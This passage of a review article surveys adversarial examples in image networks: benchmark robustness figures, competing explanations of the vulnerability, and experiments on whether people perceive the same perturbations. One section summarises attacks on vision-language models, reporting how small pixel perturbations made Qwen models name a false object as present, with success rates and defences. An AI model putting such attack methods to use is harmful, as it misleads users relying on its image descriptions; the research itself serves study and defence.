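Early defences often failed against better attack algorithms, so researchers agreed on a common test. The paper *RobustBench* describes a public leaderboard that evaluates networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and accepts stronger attacks from outside. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, an ordinary network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy. The first widely used adversarially trained network, published in 2018, reached 44.04% robust accuracy. The record is 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% on unaltered images.

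That record dates from 2024. A later entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced it to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 186 networks on four of the leaderboard's tracks and listed no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024, so either progress on this benchmark has stalled or researchers have turned to other problems.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%. For ImageNet, with the smaller budget of 4/255, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3% for a robust transformer, Swin-L, on a sample of 1,000 images. The 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey average 46.69%. Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared them with undefended networks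 of the same design and found average losses of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Part of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 comes from the test itself. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the record-holding network and, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), examined the 2,629 attacked images that it got wrong. Using labels from three team members and GPT-4, they judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed the category on its label. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters chose the same wrong category as the network, but the benchmark still counts the network's answer as an error.

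Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked set, assuming they would correctly label every image the network got right. Three raters from the research team are a weak basis for a human standard, but the finding matters to Tramèr and colleagues' argument. It suggests that the usual CIFAR-10 budget, about a tenth of the one that caused problems on MNIST, allows changes that alter people's labels, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. A network with perfect robust accuracy on this benchmark would have to ignore those changes.

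Even after this correction, the network scores about 17 points below the estimate for people on the remaining images. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that closing this gap by scaling up 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading AI chips.

### Vision-language models

Models that take both images and text remain vulnerable. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tested two open models, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, with perturbations meant to make the model describe one object in a picture as another. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the false object as the main one, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real one was.

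When each pixel value could change by at most 4/255, Qwen3-VL met all three conditions for 38.2% of 469 image pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL for 33.0%. Partial success was much more common, and Qwen3-VL confirmed that the false object was present in 80.6% of cases at 4/255 and 35.0% at 2/255. Video was even more vulnerable, with complete replacement in 35.9% of cases at 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary digital image can record. When replacement was only partial, the model often merged the two objects into one coherent scene, so its description would have given a reader little reason to suspect a problem.

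Zhang and colleagues had full access to the models' weights and did not require the perturbations to survive compression or resizing. Their figures therefore measure how sensitive the models are, and an attacker outside a laboratory would probably succeed less often. Attacks on closed models, whose weights are secret, usually need larger perturbations, of 8/255 to 16/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes closed models as vulnerable.

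Adversarially training a whole vision-language model from scratch would take too much computation, so the main defence is to retrain only the image encoder and put it back into the model. Wang and colleagues report improving on earlier versions of this defence in classification, captioning and answering questions about images, at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Zhang and colleagues replaced the main object in more than a third of pictures at twice that budget.

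## Explanations of why the divergence exists

Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic explains how thousands of tiny changes add up, but researchers have not agreed on why training produces weights that respond to them. One explanation is that the data contain patterns that predict the labels but that people do not use. Another is the size of a network's categories, and a third is the way a network packs many features into few activations.

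### Patterns that predict labels but that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two categories, whose labels y are +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted change to each image:

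average of [lowest y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

A classifier trained only for accuracy can rely heavily on differences that people cannot see. Suppose each image is reduced to two numbers that vary independently. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A person who cannot see a difference of 0.04 would never use the second number, but it separates cats from dogs better, because its averages are eight standard deviations apart and the first number's are only four. The most accurate linear classifier weights each number by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 800, and it answers "cat" when the total score is positive. A typical cat, (1, 0.02),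 scores 4 + 16 = 20. If the second number falls by 0.04, the score becomes 4 − 16 = −12 and the answer changes to "dog". The same drop in the first number lowers the score by only 0.16.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a mathematical model in which adversarial training has the same effect as assuming that every feature varies more than it really does. This reduces the weight given to faint but reliable features.

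### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. They trained a standard network on ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they chose another category, such as "cat".
3. They searched for a small perturbation that made the network answer "cat". People still saw a dog.
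4. They labelled the perturbed photograph "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version they chose the new category at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a "cat". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
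|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the network trained on random labels would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, but it scored 63.3%. One other possible explanation is that the perturbations also slightly strengthen visible features of the labeled class, such as cat features. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for only a small amount of the accuracy.

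The fixed-rule version is a stricter test because a network that learned from what people see in those images would learn to label dogs as cats, and then get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The 43.7% score means the faint patterns often outweighed the visible ones.

According to this account, adversarial examples made for one network often fool another because both have learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

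"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes training sets made in essentially the same way as model metamers, except that each search started from an unrelated photograph instead of noise. The search altered this photograph to match a target photograph's activations just before the network's final layer, and the resulting image was given the target's label. When the activations came from a standard network, the images still looked mostly like the unrelated photographs. A new network trained on them classified ordinary photographs well but had almost no robustness to adversarial examples. When the activations came from a robust network, the new network was considerably more robust, although it had only ordinary training.

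Feather and colleagues' finding that networks usually fail to recognise one another's late-stage metamers does not necessarily contradict this. A network trained on photographs can learn many predictive patterns and may not rely on the ones that a given metamer preserves, whereas a network trained only on metamers has to use whatever patterns they contain.

### How general the explanation is

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that non-robust features cause all adversarial examples. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

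Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful outside training with labels. They made images that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a network trained with labels. They then trained new networks on these images by four methods, three of them self-supervised, and compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained by the same method on natural images. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's contrastive method reached 79% of its usual accuracy with robust features and 43% with non-robust ones. Non-robust features gave 31% with the least successful method. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

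Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning. Their conclusion narrows the original explanation but doesn't overturn it, because patterns that predict labels are enough for a classifier trained on labels. It also means that the data alone do not determine which patterns a network will use.

The other half of the 2019 evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack to test networks trained on the images with only robust features, and found little robustness. Removing non-robust features from the data may therefore not be enough to make a network robust.

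### Categories that take in static

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in everything a network would confidently assign to a category, most of which no camera would ever record. For a category c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where x is any image with D pixel values between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to c.

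To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", keeping every pixel value within range. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. After collecting many such images, they work out how much the images vary along each of D perpendicular directions and compute the participation ratio,

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Three directions with variances of 4, 4 and 4 give a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because a single direction dominates. The table compares the ratios for networks' categories with those for photographs.

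| Network | Pixel values per image | Network's category | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP scores how well an image fits a written description. The researchers required a score of at least 0.6, about twice what a photograph of a cat typically gets for "an image of a cat", but the images they found still looked like static. The category for a description made of random letters was just as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", so a category's size doesn't depend on what the words mean.

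Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with a lower participation ratio. Only the categories with the lowest ratios in the most robust networks produced recognisable images. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from categories with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another, with a robust accuracy of 43%, had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000 and produced unrecognisable images.

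### How dimension relates to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a category that extends in almost every direction must come close to every image, so a small change is enough to reach it. They illustrate this with a simplified category, a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions and has a randomly placed centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

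(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The first term is divided by 6 because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The image must move all the way to the ellipsoid's position in each of the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, but only as far as its edge in the other d directions. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 510 when d is 10 and 2 when d is 3,060.

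The second term depends on the category's size. If R is close to zero, the expression is about D/6, or 512, whatever the value of d. A tiny category is far from almost every point even if it extends in every direction, so a category must be wide as well as high-dimensional to be close to most points. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii between 6 and 30, which give the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the volume they estimated for a standard network's category. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d increased.

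That is still too far to explain adversarial examples, since a perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel value has a squared length of about 3. The ellipsoid model therefore reproduces the direction of the trend but not how close together the categories are in real networks.

### Measuring the human category

The estimate of about 10 dimensions for human categories comes from photographs, not from every image that people would accept. People still see a cat after faint noise is added to a photograph of one in any direction, so strictly speaking the human category extends in all 3,072 directions. So does the category of every network, robust or not, because a small enough change to an image that the network gives a probability above 0.9 leaves that probability above 0.9. The comparison of 3,060 dimensions with 10 therefore doesn't show that networks' categories are exponentially larger.

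The participation ratio is less easily upset, because it gives little weight to directions with little variance. Suppose that noise, equal in all directions, makes up a share q of the variance in a set of images, and that photographs with a ratio of 10 supply the rest. Then

1/d = 1/3072 + (1 − q)² × (1/10 − 1/3072)

Noise that makes up 1% of the variance raises the ratio from 10 to 10.2, and noise that makes up half raises it to about 40. To raise it to 3,060, noise would have to make up more than 99% of the variance, and people would almost certainly see only static. The contrast between people and standard networks therefore remains after allowing for noise.

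The contrast with the most robust networks is less certain. A ratio of 250 corresponds to a noise share of about 81%, and people might still recognize some objects through that much noise. A fair comparison would sample the human category the same way as the network's, by starting from noise and changing it until a person confidently names the object.

An exponential difference in volume remains plausible even if the two sets have the same dimension. If one set is half as wide as the other in each of 3,072 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of 2³⁰⁷². Salvatore and colleagues did not measure these widths for people.

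### Whether large categories cause vulnerability

The correlation across 18 networks does not establish that smaller categories make a network more robust. Nobody trained these networks to have small categories. Adversarial training made many of them robust, and it could have shrunk their categories as a side effect. A better test would be to shrink the categories by some other means and measure whether robustness improves.

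The 90% threshold probably makes the difference in size look larger than it is. Robust networks typically give a probability of only 60% to 70% to photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more. The threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's category but few from a standard network's.

Salvatore and colleagues also report that images lie further from categories with lower participation ratios, but part of this relationship is built into the method. The starting noise has a ratio close to 3,072. If a small change makes the network confident, the distance is small and the sample keeps nearly all of its noise, so the ratio stays high. The search can reach a low ratio only by erasing most of the noise, which takes a large change. The researchers did check that distances from photographs follow the same pattern across networks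 as distances from noise.

Small categories are also not strictly necessary for robustness, although the paper's title suggests they are. Someone could change a network that classifies every photograph robustly so that it also confidently labels static far from any photograph as "cat". Its robust accuracy would stay the same, but its "cat" category would now include almost all possible images. Real networks may not behave like this, because training tends to change their responses to photographs and to static together. If so, the link between robustness and small categories comes from current training methods, and a different method could break it.

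### Interference between overlapping features

The third account concerns how a network stores features. If each feature is a direction in the space of activations, a stage with 100 activations has room for only 100 perpendicular directions. A network can hold more features than that if it lets the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that a later stage reads for feature j as

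aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

Here aⱼ is the true strength of feature j, and vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. The sum is interference.

In natural images few features are active at once, so interference between them stays small, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 unrelated features each overlap the "cat" direction by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading for "cat" by 0.5.

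Stevinson and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which every input number is evidence for one known category, and the right answer is the category with the most evidence. Such data have no obscure patterns for a network to exploit. When the researchers forced the information through a stage with fewer activations than categories, adversarial perturbations appeared and closely matched the formula's predictions (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the stage had as many activations as categories, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This shows that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in this setting.

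The arrangement of features also determined whether attacks on one network worked on another. With uncorrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. The researchers trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow stage before the final scores, then checked whether an attack's side effects on the scores of uninvolved categories followed the overlaps between the categories' directions. The correlation was 0.89 with only two activations for ten categories. With ten activations it was 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Part of the higher figure is due to geometry, because in a two-dimensional space any change that raises one category over another moves the remaining scores in a largely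 predictable way. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adds that these measurements use the directions of the final categories, not features recovered from earlier layers.

Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, had an effect similar to a narrow stage. As it reduced the number of directions the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference may therefore matter in some networks without a deliberate bottleneck.

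Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training and had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It reproduced the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of standard networks, which is consistent with the robust ones having less superposition.

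Gorton and Lewis can think of no other reason for this result, but activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reproduce, whether or not the features overlap. Strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary photographs did at the network's last stage, which fits their account more directly.

### Clean neurons and overlapping directions

Late in 2026, several studies questioned whether networks mix features as much as researchers had thought. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, an early image network. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had taken such neurons as a sign of superposition. When Cammarata improved the network's design without changing its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last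 layer became easy to interpret. He also estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Other studies of language models have reached similar conclusions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they have several unrelated roles. Lewis co-authored both that paper and the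 2025 paper on superposition.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and it has critics. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number of them, for each word or word fragment.

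Even if each neuron has a clear role, the neurons' effects can overlap. In the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, each block has 1,536 neurons that add their outputs to a shared list of 384 numbers. Those 1,536 output directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some must overlap. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 category scores from 512 activations, so some of its category directions must also overlap.

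The neuron studies also focus on strong activations on ordinary inputs. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The weak activations matter little on average, but an attacker can push thousands of them in the same direction. The neuron findings undermine one of the main reasons for believing that networks store unrelated features together. This makes superposition less likely to be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but does not rule out interference as a contributing cause.

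Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1 could provide a direct test of whether interference is a major cause of vulnerability. If it is, and if the new design reduced the overlap between features, the network should resist small perturbations better than the original.

### Which explanations account for which failures

| Explanation | Adversarial perturbations | Metamers that people cannot recognise |
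|---|---|---|
| Features that people do not use | A small change reverses faint patterns on which the network relies | An image can keep those patterns and lose everything people use |
| Oversized categories | Other categories lie close to every photograph | A category includes vast amounts of static |
| Interference | Many slight overlaps add up to a wrong reading | Different mixtures of features can produce the same activations |

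The experiments on non-robust features and on interference mostly concern perturbations, so applying their findings to metamers is an inference. Non-robust features explain how a network can classify a metamer the same way as the original image even when people see nothing recognizable in it. According to the cross-entropy account of Jacobsen and colleagues, any set of features that is sufficient to predict the labels satisfies the training objective. Different networks can therefore learn to rely on different patterns, which gives them idiosyncratic invariances.

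Interference between features that share activations can produce metamers. For example, a network can represent three features with two activations, as vectors of equal length 120 degrees apart. These vectors sum to zero, so an input that contains all three features in equal strength produces the same activations as an input that contains none. How much this contributes to metamers in real networks is unknown.

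The idea that a network's categories are too large accounts most directly for both metamers and adversarial examples, because Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that people cannot recognise but a network confidently classifies. These images are not quite metamers, since they match a level of confidence and not the activations of a particular photograph. Category size also describes the problem more than it explains it, because something in the data, the training objective or the way a network stores features must make the categories so large.

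For this reason the three accounts are largely compatible. If a network relies on faint patterns, a small change to an image is enough to make it confident, so most images, including static, will be close to its categories. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features alone would not explain why robust networks' categories shrink as a whole. But a network that stops using faint patterns needs larger changes to the image before it becomes confident, which would shrink its categories as a whole.

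The non-robust features account and the interference account disagree more sharply about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define fragility by how a feature responds to small changes in the image. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis extend this idea to the relabelled photographs, suggesting that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another. A new network could learn from these mixtures if it arranged its features similarly, as the artificial networks trained on correlated data did.

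## Whether people respond to the same perturbations as networks

The explanations above assume that people ignore the faint patterns that change a network's answer. This assumption is common. For example, *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes adversarial perturbations as having "virtually no effect on humans". Researchers have tested the assumption with small perturbations to photographs and with fooling images, which look meaningless to people but which a network confidently labels as objects. These tests used standard networks. Perturbations made with robust networks are a separate matter because they tend to change what a picture visibly shows.

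### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

People name a clear photograph almost perfectly, so a slight influence on their judgement would not show up in their answers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) therefore made the task harder. Its 38 participants saw each photograph for about 0.06 or 0.07 seconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

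The researchers optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to affect a new one. They placed a model of the eye in front of each network to blur the image more towards its edges. A perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32/255 of its range, eight times the 4/255 limit usual for ImageNet. People could see the perturbations, but with unlimited time they generally still saw the original object.

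A visible pattern could cause mistakes just by making a picture less clear. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture. On two networks that weren't used to make the perturbations, upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

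People made more errors with the upright perturbations too. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), whose first experiment uses the same data, puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Some of this difference may not be due to the perturbations resembling the other animal. When 50 other people classified the cats and dogs without a time limit, they still made more errors with upright perturbations (13.5%) than with the control images (8.9%), perhaps because the perturbations covered up important parts of the animal.

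In another condition, Elsayed and colleagues used an even larger budget, 40/255, and offered two answers that were both wrong. For example, they perturbed a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers. For all three pairs of categories, people chose the targeted category significantly more than half the time. This result is harder to explain by poor image quality, which alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

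### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess how a network would label a strange picture. They recruited about 200 people online for most of their experiments. The first three used 48 fooling images that an evolutionary algorithm had produced for AlexNet. The researchers told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name.

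People chose AlexNet's label over one taken at random from another picture 74% of the time. They might have relied on colour alone, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's own second choice, such as "pretzel" for the bagel picture. People still preferred the first choice. In a third experiment, participants picked from all 48 labels, and the results barely changed when the instructions simply asked what the picture was.

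Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated average agreement instead. The table gives both figures.

| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
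| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
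| Rendered 3D objects with altered textures, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first column of figures makes the agreement look stronger than it was. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random gets one match on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, about 45% of random guessers would be counted as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in the two versions of the 48-label task agreed with the network on half or more of the pictures.

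Still, 10.1% is almost five times chance. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the 48 labels by how many people chose them for each picture, the network's label came ninth or tenth on average, whereas random choices would put it near the middle. Agreement also varied greatly between pictures. One that AlexNet labels "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. People evidently saw something relevant in many pictures, but rarely enough to identify the network's category.

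### How the options and the images affect agreement

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial features such as colour and curvature to eliminate unlikely labels. To test this, they showed 200 people ten of the 48 pictures, with four labels for each. Half the participants saw the network's label with three random ones, and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. The rest saw it with three labels chosen to fit the picture. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This second group chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

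This result shows that what people see in the orange curve fits several categories about equally well. They may still see something of a volcano in it, since labels chosen for their resemblance to the picture were bound to lower agreement. The network, by contrast, was more than 99% confident in its label, even though its thousand options included the lighter, the missile and the table lamp.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which images they saw. The algorithm had made five fooling images for each category, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like that category. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and significantly below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. Selecting images this way guarantees some difference, but it is hard to argue that people and the network share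 a concept of, say, a penguin when only one of two images the network confidently labels a penguin looks like one to people.

In a third experiment, 198 people chose among ten labels. They agreed with the network on 26% of images made for ImageNet networks, but for networks that classify handwritten digits, they agreed on only about 10%, which is chance level. Dujmović and colleagues then made their own coloured static by following the gradients of AlexNet and ResNet-18. Participants who had to pick which of three such images matched a category performed at chance, and they did not do significantly better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone's static came from an evolutionary algorithm and often had a faint object near the centre, which may explain why their participants could match some of it.

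The last experiment used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. If an image fools many networks because it contains real features of a category, people should find it easier to recognize that category in the image. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the other labels were random, but slightly below chance when the other labels were for similar-looking things. In the second condition, two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more often than with the networks, so they were not answering at random.

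Zhou and Firestone had already conceded that people probably could not decipher one famous kind of example, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after thousands of tiny changes. They attribute this to the limits of eyesight rather than to how people categorise objects, since the eye may not resolve the changes. Some such perturbations are too small to alter any pixel value on an ordinary screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of eyesight cannot be the main reason people and networks disagree, because other attacks fool networks by changing an object's pose or colour, which people see clearly but do not treat as a change of object.

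### Pairs of images with unlimited time

The fooling images were plainly odd, and Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations were large. Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255, and let people look as long as they liked. Each participant saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named category, such as a cat. The researchers generated the perturbations with an ensemble of six networks and made them resistant to changes in viewing angle and size, since participants used their own computers.

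| The two versions of the photograph | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to look more or less like a cat to networks | 389 | 3 to 5 percentage points |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", with the same perturbation or its mirror image | 396 | 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 percentage points |

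Cats here stand for all the categories tested, including dogs, birds and bottles. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over all four perturbation budgets. The bias grew with the budget but was already statistically reliable at 2/255.

Each design has a possible weakness that another makes up for. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The second avoids this by comparing a perturbation with its mirror image. People found the correctly aligned version more distorted, but Veerabadran and colleagues showed that people did not base their choices on distortion. In the third, people answered different questions about the same pair in different blocks of trials. Their choices depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks, which would not have happened if they had always chosen the sharper or more distorted image. But the questions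 can sound absurd, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat.

Perturbations that had a larger effect on people also tended to have a larger effect on a network not used to make them, though the correlations were weak (0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments). People still made relatively few errors when classifying single images, even with perturbations of 16/255, so the perturbations did not simply turn the pictures into something else.

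### Why a forced choice can reveal a weak influence

In an ordinary photograph of a dog, the evidence for a dog is much stronger than the evidence for anything else. Suppose a person's impression of how much more the photograph looks like a dog than a cat varies from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 1, and the person says "cat" whenever that impression falls below zero. If the average is 3, the person says "cat" 0.13% of the time. A perturbation that lowers the average by 0.07 raises the error rate to 0.17%, a change that an experiment would almost certainly miss.

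Showing the photograph only briefly weakens the evidence for the dog. If the average evidence falls to 1, the same perturbation increases errors from 15.9% to 17.6%. Comparing two versions of the photograph reveals the effect more clearly, because the evidence for the dog is common to both and cancels out. Only the difference of 0.07 remains, and the person picks the perturbed version as more cat-like 52% of the time. Each participant in the pair experiments made 96 such choices, not counting attention checks, so about 390 people gave some 37,000 answers, enough for the average to reveal even a small bias.

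The 52% figure comes from Veerabadran and colleagues' cat-or-truck design at 2/255. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose in the predicted direction 85.3% of the time. In the example above, a score that high would require a shift of about 1.5, roughly 20 times the human shift. The comparison is rough because a network gives the same answer to an image every time, while people sometimes answer without paying attention, which pulls their score towards 50%.

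Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, beyond simple ones such as brightness and contrast. They doubt that the shared bias comes from similarities between a network's design and the brain's, because perturbations from two very different kinds of network affected people. In convolutional networks, early units each cover a small area, much as cells in the visual cortex do, while vision transformers relate distant parts of an image directly. In one comparison, perturbations from convolutional networks produced a bias of 1.5 percentage points and those from transformers produced 2.5 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

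When people directly compared the two kinds of perturbation at 16/255, they judged the transformers' version closer to the target category at a rate 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. The transformers' perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely, and this correlated weakly with people's preferences (0.16). But this experiment did not ask two different questions about the same pair as a safeguard, so people may partly have preferred whichever perturbation had more visible structure.

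The researchers suggest several causes for the large gap that remains. People learn from much richer experience than a set of labelled photographs, and they use vision for many purposes besides naming things. They also perceive scenes as objects in three dimensions, and their visual cortex has many feedback connections, which most image networks lack. Other studies have found that each of these properties can make networks more robust, but the experiments on people did not test which of them matters.

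### Speech that listeners cannot transcribe

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, found a similar contrast between listening tests. They used a method from Carlini and colleagues (2016) that removes from recorded phrases whatever a speech recogniser does not use. Like model metamers, the processed recordings keep what the machine uses but lose much of what people rely on. No listener in the 2016 study could transcribe them. The recogniser was a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method, rather than a neural network, so the experiments are better evidence of how to test people than of what networks share with them.

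Lepori and Firestone recruited 100 people for each of five experiments and replaced transcription with a choice between two answers, so chance was 50%.

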